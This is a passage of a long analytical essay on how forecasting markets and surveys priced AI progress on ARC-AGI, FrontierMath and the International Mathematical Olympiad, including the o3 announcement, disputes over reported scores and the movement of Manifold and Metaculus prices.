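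Questions about when an AI would first reach 85% attracted far fewer people. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) opened on 24 July, and its title did not mention cost or open-source code. Only four people made forecasts, with a median of 8 July 2026 and quartiles of 27 June 2025 and 5 March 2028.

The other Metaculus question had eleven forecasters and a median of 13 July 2025 in the copy stored in January 2025, cited earlier. Another copy, stored seven weeks later on 22 February 2025, has only six forecasters and a median of February 2026, with quartiles of June 2025 and January 2027. The number of forecasters on a question hardly ever falls, so the copy with six almost certainly shows an earlier state of the question. In that case, the median moved about seven months earlier as five more people joined, but neither copy shows whether this happened before or after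 o3.

The largest of these markets on Manifold, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, had 202 traders, Ṁ370,000 of trading and a price of 49% in a copy stored on 16 December 2024, four days before the o3 announcement. The newest dated item in its comments is a research paper from November 2024, and nobody mentions o3, so the price almost certainly dates from the five weeks before the announcement. It succeeded a market on the 2024 prize, which nobody won.

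The price had probably reached 75% at some point in the summer, because one of the early comments accompanies an order to buy Ṁ50,000 of YES at 75%, and such an order stays open only when the price is at or above its limit. A later trader bought at 54%. The price therefore fell by about a third while the best score rose by more than half. Such a fall can be reasonable, because each month without a winner leaves less time, and the organisers had announced that they were working on a harder test. The early price was not based on much. Asked why 85% seemed reachable when the record was about 30%, one optimist said the view was mostly "vibes", adding that the tasks seemed easy, that companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and that beating the benchmark would bring status.

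These forecasts can be compared as probabilities for the end of 2025 if the probability between two quartile dates is assumed to be spread evenly. On that basis, the four Metaculus forecasters gave about a 37% chance that any AI would have reached 85% by then, the six gave about 45% and the eleven about 71%. Manifold's traders gave 49% to a narrower event, an open-source system reaching 85% on the private tasks within the prize's computing limits. Any system that won the prize would also be an AI that scored 85%, so a prize win could not be more likely than the event on Metaculus. Either the four Metaculus forecasters were too pessimistic or the 202 Manifold traders were too optimistic, though the two forecasts came from different dates. With so few people on the Metaculus questions, the spread from 37% to 71% mainly reflects who happened to answer.

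### The o3 scores

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, along with a FrontierMath score about as surprising as its ARC-AGI results. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize had run the ARC-AGI tests at two settings that OpenAI chose. In one, o3 made 6 attempts at each task, and in the other 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. The results below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The costs assume $80 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the price ARC Prize adopted in December 2025.

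| Tasks | Attempts per task | Score | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | about $8,900 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 |

The 75.7% run cost less than the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, so it qualified and took first place, 22 points above the score published two days earlier. The 87.5% run was the first to score above 85% on the semi-private set, but it cost far too much to qualify.

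Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's report, described the result as a surprising "step-function increase" and said all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. He kept his view of why earlier language models had done so badly, arguing that more computing would not have brought GPT-4 to this level and that o3 must therefore contain a new idea. He guessed that o3 searches among many possible chains of thought, with another model judging which are promising. He also said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some tasks that are very easy for people.

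In a later comment on his own post, Greenblatt called his June forecasts reasonable, though perhaps a bit underconfident in AI progress. At about $20 per task, o3 had matched his estimate of how typical crowd workers would score on the semi-private tasks, and he thought it had probably taken much less ARC-specific effort than the $10 million project he had imagined. He noted that o3 would still have fallen short of 85% at $100 per task, but thought he should probably have put the chance of reaching that score above 35%. He had not expected o3's score so soon because he had not expected OpenAI to work on ARC-AGI specifically.

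Chollet and Greenblatt disagreed in June about whether language models could learn while answering. By December, their explanations of o3 were closer than their forecasts. Greenblatt had predicted that larger models with the right tools and prompts would beat the benchmark, and Chollet had said that beating it would take new ideas. O3 was a language model that had learned to search, so each could claim some support from it. The organisers' judgement in September that existing approaches were insufficient looks weaker, because o3 was the successor to the o1 models they had just tested.

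OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, which complicates the comparison with earlier models. The benchmark's designers meant these tasks for training, and they were not in the test. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 trained without them, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the score came from this training.

### Trading on the day

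Two comments are the best evidence of how traders reacted. One comes from Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, which Greenblatt created because the grand prize excluded closed models. The market had a separate contract for each of several dates, the earliest 1 January 2025. In December 2024, around the time of the o3 announcement, a trader sold Ṁ477 of YES on the 1 January contract and commented that 83% was very close and that they had lost mana by trading before reading the fine print.

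The trader probably saw a score above 85%, bought YES at a raised price, and sold at a loss after learning that the cost limit ruled out the runs above 85%. If so, the contract's price jumped and soon fell back. The comment doesn't give the purchase or sale price, so the size and duration of the jump are unknown.

Greenblatt also mentioned, in grading his forecasts, that he had "lost some mana" because o3 came sooner than he expected. He did not name the market. The 2025 contract settled as NO, so a bet against it would have won, and his loss probably came from a contract with a later date or from another market. Either way, he had been betting on slower progress even though he had studied the benchmark closely and had run the best public test of a language model on it.

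Greenblatt's own rules made the first hours harder to trade. Greenblatt had set a limit "roughly in line" with $10,000 but acknowledged that it was unclear how to treat a private model without a published price, such as o3. ARC Prize had to assume a price. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded on the day that the cheaper run on the public tasks had cost $6,677, which works out at $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize repriced o3 at the rate for a more expensive model, o1-pro, which raised the cost of the run to $66,772. That figure is still in its table, although the other runs now use a rate of $80 per million tokens. At that rate, the same run costs about $8,900.

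The cost given for the cheap run was well under the limit on the day of the announcement but well over it in spring 2025. The difference did not affect the market, because the run scored 82.8%, about nine tasks out of 400 short of 85%. If it had solved those tasks, the market's outcome would have depended on which price Greenblatt accepted.

Reaching 85% on the public tasks with o3 would have cost an estimated $20,000 to $27,000 at the price published on the day, which is within a factor of three of the market's limit. If accuracy rises steadily with each doubling of computing, as it did in OpenAI's chart for o1, the two public-set runs suggest that o3 would have needed three or four times as much computing as in the cheap run. This estimate rests on only two measurements. On the semi-private tasks, where the cheap run was more than 9 points short of 85%, the same reasoning suggests that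 o3 would have needed more than fifty times as much computing as in the cheap run.

### Three settlements of one result

Metaculus resolved its July question as 20 December 2024. Only the expensive o3 runs scored above 85%, so whoever resolved the question did not treat cost as an obstacle. The result came eighteen months before the median forecast and six months before the lower quartile. If the forecasters spread a quarter of their probability evenly from the question's opening to June 2025, and gave none to earlier dates, the result falls at about the 11th percentile. The forecasters clearly underpredicted progress, but there were only four of them, and even a well-calibrated group would see a result this early about one time in nine.

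The outcome of the other Metaculus question, which has almost the same wording, is less clear. The copy stored on 3 January 2025 shows no resolution and a median forecast still more than six months away. The copy may have been out of date, or nobody had yet resolved the question. If its rules required more than a score above 85%, forecasters may have known that o3 didn't qualify.

Greenblatt's market settled as NO for 2024. A trader argued in the comments that o3 had passed 85% but had far exceeded the cost limit, and Greenblatt's rules supported this. The rules otherwise favored o3. Greenblatt had promised to count a result from the day it was first reported, even if the model, like o3, wasn't yet public. He had also excluded only methods that seemed heavily fitted to the public tasks, and o3's 75.7% on the semi-private set was strong evidence that it wasn't.

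The ARC grand prize remained unclaimed. o3 could not have won it because the contest had closed almost six weeks before the announcement and its rules excluded closed models. The o3 result therefore could not prove the 49% forecast on the grand prize right or wrong. At most, it gave traders a reason to raise the price, since other teams might copy o3's approach in an open model or train a smaller one on its answers, a route that one of them had already mentioned.

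Chollet also reported that a large ensemble of the contest's low-compute programs could solve 81% of the private tasks, 4 points short of the prize threshold. The best single entry had solved 55.5%. The programs evidently solved different tasks, so progress could come from combining existing methods as well as from inventing new ones. However, the prize went to individual systems, and an ensemble would also have had to run all its programs within the time limit.

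The same score of 87.5% counted as a success on Metaculus and a failure on one Manifold market, and it left the status of the prize unchanged. All three outcomes were correct under their own rules. A person who looked up only the Manifold result could easily conclude that the sceptics had been right about 2024, while the Metaculus result suggests that progress came far sooner than the crowd expected.

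### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 model it released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) quotes ARC Prize's new results for the released model, which scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium on the semi-private tasks of the original benchmark. These scores were 20 to 35 points below the cheaper December run and about level with what Berman had achieved by building on older models.

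The December result stands despite the lower scores, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and OpenAI's preview model did produce the answers. The lower scores do show that the result depended heavily on a version the public never got to use. A question about when the first AI would reach 85% would resolve to December 2024, while one about the first publicly available model to do so would still have been open in spring 2025.

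Traders on Greenblatt's market nevertheless remained confident that someone would reach 85% on the public tasks within the cost limit. An archived copy from June 2025, two months after the release of o3, shows the contract ending on 1 January 2026 priced at 91%. Only 65 people had traded in the market by then, and three of its four contracts were still open.

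## FrontierMath forecasts before and after o3, November 2024 to January 2025

The forecasting record is better for FrontierMath than for ARC-AGI, where forecasts came from small groups and it is rarely clear whether they answered before or after the o3 announcement. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of its problems. Six weeks later OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. A public survey about the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 had opened almost three weeks before that report, and it stayed open for another month afterward.

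The o3 announcement came close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event sorts people into groups much as a laboratory experiment would. Hundreds of people forecast the same quantity for the same date on the same website, and the news arrived on a single day. The best FrontierMath score rose about twelvefold, far more than the best scores on the other AI benchmarks in the survey. The best score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, barely moved from 0.6, and the best scores on the cybersecurity and computer-use tests didn't change.

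### Who answered, and what they saw

AI Digest, a website of explainers and demonstrations about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, ran the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* when many people were arguing about whether AI progress had stalled. It invited them to record their expectations for 2025 before the results came in. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Five questions were about benchmark scores, and the rest covered OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models, the revenue of AI companies and public concern about AI. People could skip any question, and 353 answered the one on FrontierMath.

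Most respondents heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes them as a fairly junior group with strong views. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If this group underpredicted a benchmark, general doubt about AI was probably not the reason.

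Before o3, the background page for the FrontierMath question listed Gemini 1.5 Pro and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2%, and o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o at 1%. It reported that three mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal all found the problems exceptionally hard. One of them, Terence Tao, thought that in the near future people without expert knowledge of the area could solve them only by combining a graduate student's skills with AI and algebra software. But when Epoch AI repeated a few problems five times, o1-preview solved them more reliably than other models, so the organisers expected it to score above 2% with more testing. This gave careful readers some reason to think that reasoning models were already ahead of the published scores.

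### The median before o3 and the median after

Binksmith and colleagues plot both medians on a chart, but in writing they and Epoch AI state only how far the medians were from other numbers. Epoch AI puts the median from before o3 "around 30% below" the final score of 40.7%, and the later one around 10% too high. "Around 30% below" could mean a median of about 28.5%, if the gap is 30 percent of the score, or about 10.7%, if it is 30 percentage points.

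Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 24% had already beaten the earlier median by the end of 2024, which rules out a median of 28.5%. The gap between the earlier median and the final score must therefore be in percentage points, which puts that median at about 11%. Epoch AI makes both comparisons in one sentence, so the later median was presumably about 10 points above the final score, or roughly 50%. Both medians are rounded and could be off by several points, but the earlier one can't have reached 24%.

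Forecasts made before the o3 announcement centred on about 11%, and those made after it centred on about 50%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists 138 people who forecast before o3 and 275 who forecast after it, among everyone it ranked. If the FrontierMath answers divided in the same proportion, about 118 came before and 235 after. The combined median of 40% was very near the final score, but it describes neither group and depends on the fact that about two-thirds of respondents happened to answer after the announcement.

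Part of the jump was automatic, because the question was about the best score reached by the end of 2025, so anyone who accepted 24% for o3 had to answer at least 24%. But the later group also expected a larger gain in percentage points. Before o3, the median respondent expected the score to rise about 9 points over the following year, from 2% to 11%. Afterwards, the median respondent expected a rise of about 26 points, from 24% to 50%. The expected gain shrank as a multiple, from more than fivefold to about twofold, which is natural for a score that can't exceed 100%.

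The two groups were made up of different people, which weakens the experiment. Well-known AI researchers, including Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, shared their own forecasts, and their followers may have joined later. In January, *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)* urged readers to take part before the deadline and pass the survey on to prominent commentators. Late recruits may already have been more optimistic about AI. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 also tended to give higher FrontierMath forecasts. Still, the audience would have had to change enormously to move the median from 11% to 50% in a few weeks, and the rise in the FrontierMath record is a much simpler explanation.

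After the announcement, the organisers also changed the survey page, adding o3 at the top of the list of scores with a note that the 24% was unconfirmed. Later respondents therefore had both the news and a prominent number beside the question, and the survey responses can't be used to separate the two effects. Somebody who had only vaguely heard about o3, or who doubted OpenAI's claim, may have trusted the figure more because AI Digest had printed it.

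Cotra's answers, registered on 13 December 2024, show what one informed person expected a week before the o3 announcement. She reviewed them a year later in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the survey, but FrontierMath was the exception. She had no way of foreseeing that one model would raise that score so far within a week.

The AI Futures Project's rankings show how much forecasters who answered after o3 gained from knowing about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a staff member, came 41st overall and 8th among those who answered before o3, so only eight of the top 41 had answered early. About fourteen would match their share of the whole field. The ranking covers all the questions, so FrontierMath explains only part of the gap.

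### Metaculus and Manifold

AI Digest also put its questions on Metaculus and Manifold, where far fewer people answered. An undated copy of Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows a median forecast of 14% for the best FrontierMath score, from five forecasters. The copy almost certainly predates the o3 announcement, because a later forecast of 14% would have been below a score OpenAI had already reported. The median is close to the 11% from AI Digest's own survey, but five forecasts add little evidence to that survey's more than one hundred.

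A weekly change of 14.5 appears next to the 14%, with no visible plus or minus sign. If this is the change in the median in percentage points, it must have been a fall, since a rise would have started below zero. The median would then have been about 28.5% a week earlier, when perhaps two or three people had answered. Later forecasters were apparently more pessimistic, and they moved the median away from the eventual result just before o3 appeared.

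Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) opened on 4 December. In a copy stored on 22 February 2025, it had 15 forecasters and a median of 65.7%, with quartiles of 52% and 78.5%. The median had risen by more than 50 points, which is larger than the difference between the two survey groups. Not all of the rise was a response to o3, because OpenAI had since reported 32% for o3-mini. The forecasters put only a quarter of the probability below 52%, a little over twice the score announced for o3.

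Not every group of forecasters expected slow progress before o3 was announced. Manifold's question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* is preserved in a copy saved on 30 November 2024, before the announcement. It shows an open order for Ṁ25,000 of YES at 30%, so the price was at least that high. The question allowed two years instead of one, but its 85% threshold was far above the 11% that the survey's respondents expected by the end of the first year. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless the traders expected most of the progress in 2026 or gave much more weight to a sudden jump.

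Manifold's version of the survey question divided the possible scores into ranges, each with its own contract. This design gives a rough idea of what the organisers thought plausible. The highest range ran from 30% to 100%, while the space below it had four ranges, three of them under 20%. In a copy stored on 18 January 2025, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* shows these prices:

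| Best score by the end of 2025 | Price |
|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | 0.6% |
| 5% to 10% | 0.5% |
| 10% to 20% | 0.7% |
| 20% to 30% | 9% |
| 30% to 100% | 89% |

The prices show little more than that traders expected some improvement on o3. A trader who expected 35% and one who expected 95% would both have bought the top contract. A commenter suggested a new market with finer divisions above 30% to Manifold and to Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers. Manifold opened one, explaining that it preferred to redraw markets whenever AI exceeded expectations because starting with twenty ranges would spread trading too thinly. The practice is reasonable, but it means that a reader who sees an old market at 89% can't tell how wrong the original expectations were.

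The new market had a single range from 0% to 35% and five above it. One version used Sweepcash, a second currency that Manifold offered for a while and that users could exchange for real money. When Manifold ended that scheme, it settled the FrontierMath contracts at partial values of 38% for a score of 65% or more, 21% for 50% to 65%, and 6% for less than 35%. These are rare prices with a firm date, 12 February 2025. Manifold lists 14 traders for this version. Spreading the probability evenly within each range puts their median at about 56%, a little above the median of the survey's later group. In a copy of the play-money version stored on 29 October 2025, 113 traders had the lowest range at 57% and the highest at 5%.

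No surviving price shows how traders reacted in the first hours after the o3 announcement. Manifold's old market had reached 89% within 29 days, probably much sooner, but the copies don't show exactly when.

### How much of the 25% counted

Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* gives o3's exact score as 25.2%, and its rules accepted that figure as the record to beat. Its background text wrongly describes FrontierMath as a collection of olympiad and other contest problems, so anyone who relied on it would have misjudged how an olympiad gold related to the score. AI Digest had a stricter rule, counting a system only if its computing cost was no higher than the wages a person would need to reach the same score. OpenAI had shown two results for o3, about 8% and about 25%, without giving the cost of either.

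Eric Neyman, a trader on Manifold, asked Lifland how he would settle the question if it ended immediately. Neyman himself guessed 5% to 10%, based on the lower result. Lifland answered by comparing what o3 and human mathematicians would cost at each score. A comment by an Epoch AI employee suggested that OpenAI had spent roughly as much on FrontierMath as on ARC-AGI, so Lifland guessed that o3 cost $20 per problem for the 8% result and $10,000 per problem for the 25% result. He guessed that people would cost $200 per problem to reach 8% (about four hours of a graduate student's time) and $1,000 per problem to reach 25% (about three days).

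At a score of 8%, o3 cost a tenth as much as people, and at 25% it cost ten times as much. Lifland assumed that scores rise by the same amount each time spending grows by a given factor, so each pair of guesses forms a straight line on a logarithmic cost scale. The two lines cross at about 16%, where o3 and a person would each cost roughly $450 per problem.

He then revised the estimate because he decided the Epoch AI employee had probably meant total spending. FrontierMath has several hundred problems and the ARC-AGI test had 100, so the same total gives a lower cost per problem. With $7 for the 8% result and $1,200 for the 25% result, the lines cross at about 24% and roughly $920 per problem. AI Digest adopted the 24% figure and marked it as unconfirmed. The number in its survey, which Cotra and others repeated, was thus an estimate of how much of OpenAI's 25% result qualified.

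It was still generous to call the figure a measurement, since a different reading of one employee's remark had moved it by 8 points. AI Digest did, however, reject another result OpenAI reported, o3's 71.7% on a software-engineering benchmark, because it came from the best of five attempts, and an engineer fixing a real fault can't see which attempt is correct.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, and Binksmith and colleagues note that OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. Access alone doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but outsiders could not rule this out from the score, as they could have if only Epoch AI had the problems. The held-back set allows a partial check, since a model that had learned the answers should do worse on problems OpenAI had never seen. But a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points,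 so the check would detect only a large advantage.

Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%, but they used the model released in April 2025, not the one OpenAI had tested in December. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI exaggerated, since the gap could also reflect a change in the model, a difference in computing time, or better software around it. Still, the public never had a version of o3 that independent testers could confirm at 25%.

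The claim that o3 had passed the forecast for the end of 2025 a year early depends on which of these figures is right.

| Score for o3 | Basis | Above the earlier median of about 11%? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | Neyman's guess, from the lower result | No |
| 16% | Lifland's first estimate | Yes |
| 18.7% | Epoch AI's best result for the released model | Yes |
| 24% | Lifland's revised estimate, used by AI Digest | Yes |
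| 25.2% | OpenAI's figure | Yes |

The earlier forecasts can be defended only on the strictest reading, and even then most of a year's expected progress would have come in three weeks. The doubts about the 25% are good reasons to dispute the size of the surprise, but not its direction.

### Repricing on a company's own number

Raising an 11% forecast after the announcement was clearly right. The later group's median missed the final score by about 10 points, a third of the earlier group's miss. Deciding how far to raise it was harder, and the source of the 25% mattered because AI Digest eventually settled the question on Epoch AI's tests.

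A forecaster in January 2025 who expected OpenAI's 25.2% score for o3 to double in a year would have predicted 50.4%, almost exactly the median of the later group. Doubling Epoch AI's 18.7% gives 37.4%. A forecaster who expected a gain of about 25 points would have predicted 50% from OpenAI's figure and 44% from Epoch AI's. Both forecasts based on Epoch AI's figure would have been within about 3 points of the final 40.7%, so the difference between the two companies' tests of o3 could account for most of the later group's error. Nobody could have made this correction in January, since Epoch AI had not yet tested o3, but a forecaster could have allowed for the chance that an independent score would be lower.

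The 25% score also encouraged a misleading picture of the remaining problems. Epoch AI describes FrontierMath as roughly a quarter undergraduate-level problems, half graduate-level and a quarter research-level. This suggested that o3 had solved the easiest quarter, and that a model able to solve the graduate-level problems too would score about 75%. Epoch AI's reviewer found a forecast of 75% reasonable as late as May 2025, but later gave two reasons why it was wrong. The levels only loosely match what AI systems find hard, partly because a model can sometimes reach the right answer by an informal argument without the full mathematics. The reviewer also thought many forecasters had reacted slightly too strongly to o3.

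Traders faced a different risk, because a market can pay out on a company's reported score before anyone has checked it. Manifold settled its old market in the top range, above 30%, because OpenAI had reported 32% for o3-mini, although Epoch AI had measured 11%. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*, settled as YES on 20 February 2025, presumably for the same reason.

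In the comments on Manifold's new market, one trader argued that companies have every incentive to inflate their scores, and that results are meaningful only if everyone takes the test under the same conditions. The trader compared OpenAI's run to sitting a school exam with unlimited time and internet access. Another replied that the 32% score was a real achievement by a larger system built around o3-mini, which could try a problem many times and compare its attempts without seeing the answer. This second trader argued that the system's score is the one that matters because people will use the system, but conceded that AI Digest had not confirmed the 32% and that Manifold might have to reverse the earlier settlement if AI Digest rejected it.

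Both traders had a point. The first wanted to compare models, which requires identical conditions. The second wanted to know what the best available system could do, which is closer to the wording of the market. Anyone betting on the top range in January 2025 had to predict both mathematical progress and whose test would count. Bets on that range paid out on o3-mini's score under OpenAI's conditions, but the model would have fallen 19 points short under Epoch AI's.

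## Olympiad markets from July 2024 to the eve of the 2025 contest

Two Manifold markets priced an AI's chances of winning an olympiad gold during the year before the 2025 contest. Austin Chen's market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet covered any olympiad up to 2025. A second market, which a user called Jack opened after July 2024, covered only the 2025 contest and held the AI to the human time limit. Chen's market rose from a price between 19% and 39% to above 80% in the winter, then fell to 45% by 12 July 2025, three days before the contest. Google DeepMind caused the largest rise, but no single piece of news explains the fall.

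### One point short of gold

The rise followed Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), published on 25 July. The company reported that two of its systems had together solved four of the six problems from that month's olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, Problem 4, within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal notation. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants had solved.

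Two former olympiad gold medallists, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the four solutions under the contest's rules and gave each the full 7 points, for a total of 28. The gold threshold that year was 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The systems scored zero on the two combinatorics problems (questions about counting and arrangement), and one point on either would have been enough for gold.

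They had not worked under contest conditions, however. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. Before the contest, AlphaProof had practised on about a million ordinary problems that a language model had translated into Lean. It searched for a chain of proof steps, Lean checked the result, and each verified proof became training material. During the contest it kept training on variations of the problem it was working on until it could prove the original, which partly explains the delay. To meet the human time limit, it would have needed much more computing power or a way to manage with less practice.

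### The leak and the jump

Before the announcement, an online article, since retracted, reported that DeepMind had reached silver level. The page for Chen's market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, shows a 20-point rise beside the comment about this article and a 30-point rise beside the link to the official announcement, but gives no times for either. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of the news, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, put the market price at 69%. The comment was probably posted at 23:47 UTC on 25 July, the time stamp on one of the incoming links listed by *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

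If the two rises were separate, the price before the leak was about 19%. If the 30-point rise includes the earlier 20 points, it was about 39%. The news thus multiplied the odds of a gold by between 3.5 and 9.5. Both possible starting prices were above Yudkowsky's 16% and far above Christiano's 8%. Because of the leak, part of the move came before the official announcement, so the speed of the repricing cannot be measured.

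The LessWrong commenter estimated that at 69% Yudkowsky could expect to win more than half a bit of credit. A 69% chance of winning one bit and a 31% chance of losing about an eighth of a bit give an expected gain of 0.65 bits.

Whether the result justified such a jump depended on why the systems had missed gold. If the only obstacles were one point and the running time, another year of engineering would probably remove them. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's AI reaches milestone in International Mathematical Olympiad* mentioned the missed time limit but presented the score as not far behind those of the gold-medal winners. If the obstacle was combinatorics, a gold in 2025 would depend on the organisers choosing few hard combinatorics problems. Even the silver was open to dispute, as a reply to a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI get bronze or silver on any International Math Olympiad* listed the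 manual translation into Lean as one possible reason to disqualify it.

### Jack's stricter rules

Jack advertised Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* as a similar market with clearer criteria and an earlier deadline. The AI could use any amount of computing power but could not query the internet or see the problems beforehand. Reliable publications had to report the result by 20 August 2025.

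Traders soon noticed that these rules did not require the AI to be finished before the contest, so a company could try many versions of its system, or adjust one after reading the problems, and report whichever succeeded. Jack replied that AlphaProof already tried huge numbers of proof strategies, so a collection of versions could count as the system, provided nobody chose among them after seeing the problems. He also doubted that any number of versions of the existing AlphaProof would solve the combinatorics problems. A stricter rule would have required open code, and he wanted criteria that would have accepted DeepMind's silver if it had met the time limit.

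The market stood at 65% in a copy stored on 20 September 2024, with 36 traders and Ṁ8,832 traded. Earlier, a trader had an open offer to buy Ṁ2,000 of NO at 59%, which suggests that the price was lower then.

### O1, o3 and o3-mini

OpenAI's o1, released in September, barely affected the price. The page of Chen's market highlights a comment about the release but attaches no price change to it. One trader bought Ṁ1,000 of YES and argued that a language model could now win mathematics contests without special training, given more time for hard problems. Another replied that time was the reason the price was only 70%. Comments from that autumn on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* include an order for Ṁ10,000 of NO at 72% and a later one for Ṁ10,000 of YES at 70%, so the price had hardly moved since the night of the silver announcement.

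The o3 announcement of 20 December had a larger effect. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader bought Ṁ5,000 of YES and moved the price from 81% to 82%, and another called "the jump to 85%" a striking change from the year before. A third trader did not see why o3 had mattered so much, arguing that AlphaProof had caused the first jump, that nobody had heard of it since July, and that reasoning models had trouble writing rigorous proofs.

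The best answer came from a trader who pointed out that o3 offered a second route to gold, since a successor might succeed even if AlphaProof did not. If AlphaProof had a 70% chance and the second route was independent, a total of 82% implies a 40% chance for language models alone. That was high for models that could not yet reliably write an olympiad proof, although a single system could also combine the two routes. Jack's market rose too, to 77% in a copy saved on 31 January 2025.

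Chen's market page also shows a 7-point rise beside a trader's comment about o3-mini. The trader proposed testing the model on the 2024 olympiad, with results possible within the week, and argued that a gold should settle the market if o3-mini had never seen the problems. Eric Neyman, who bought Ṁ10,000 of NO during the argument, replied that the bet required an AI built before the contest. Christiano then wrote that he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad. Some of the rise may therefore have reflected hopes of an early settlement, which Christiano's answer should have ended.

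The unclear rules had already ended the cash version of Chen's market. Manifold staff later said they had opened this Sweepcash copy too hastily, since the criteria were not good enough for a cash market. It settled as N/A (no result), so it does not help compare play-money and real-money prices.

### An old system in a new paper

In February 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reported that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 42 of the 50 geometry problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024 (84%), compared with 54% for its predecessor. The system's own geometry language could express 44 of the problems (88%), so what that language could express had become the main limit on its score.

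One trader first reported this as 84% of all olympiad problems, then corrected the comment. Another thought the improvement, along with the progress of reasoning models, should be enough for gold. But DeepMind had given almost the same figure, 83%, in July 2024, and the paper described the system that had helped win the silver. Traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* worked this out in the comments within a few exchanges. Raising the price because of the paper would have meant counting the same evidence twice. The paper also had no bearing on combinatorics.

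### The proof study of March 2025

The strongest public evidence against a gold came from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the international contest and helps to select the American team. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing reasoning models on the 2025 problems within hours of their release, and reported the results in *Proof or Bluff?*. Each model tried each problem four times. Two judges marked the proofs for each problem out of 7. All four judges on the panel had been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one.

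Most models scored under 5% of the 42 points. O3-mini averaged 0.9 points, despite the strong FrontierMath score OpenAI had reported for it. The seven models produced only one perfect solution in 168 attempts. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. The most common fault was a gap or error in the logic. Models also checked a pattern on small numbers and then claimed it held for all numbers, which often works when only the final answer counts.

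QwQ, a Chinese reasoning model, correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the condition in Problem 5, but then spoiled its proof by giving only the number 2 as its answer. Training for short answers had apparently led it to treat every problem as having one final value.

Petrov and colleagues also tried to replace their judges with language models. Two of the three inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. The third was closer to the human marks but favoured models from its own company. None was a reliable grader, which was discouraging for anyone who hoped that reinforcement learning would soon improve models' proofs.

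Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Petrov and colleagues graded after the first group, scored 10.3 points, or about 25%, almost all of them on the two easiest problems. A trader on Jack's market worried that the solutions might already have been in its training data, because it was tested on 2 April, two weeks after the contest, though Petrov and colleagues count it among the models released before the problems became public. Its score probably did reflect better proof-writing, but it was less than half of a typical gold-medal score.

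Jack's market reacted mildly, falling from 77% at the end of January to 69% in an undated copy whose comments discuss both the study and Gemini's result. The fall roughly cancelled the rise after o3, as one would expect if the study had persuaded traders to discount language models and rely on AlphaProof again. Several Manifold commenters argued for doing so, and one of them bought Ṁ500 of YES.

### From 69% to about 40%

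The surviving copies of Jack's market, ordered by trading volume, show where the price went next.

| Traders | Volume | Price of YES | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Ṁ8,832 | 65% | stored 20 September 2024 |
| 52 | Ṁ37,000 | 77% | stored 31 January 2025 |
| 142 | Ṁ110,000 | 69% | undated copy, after 2 April 2025 |
| 206 | Ṁ150,000 | 51% | stored 24 May 2025 |
| 216 | Ṁ150,000 | 52% | undated copy |
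| 294 | Ṁ250,000 | 44% | stored 1 July 2025 |
| 318 | Ṁ280,000 | 38% | stored 9 July 2025 |
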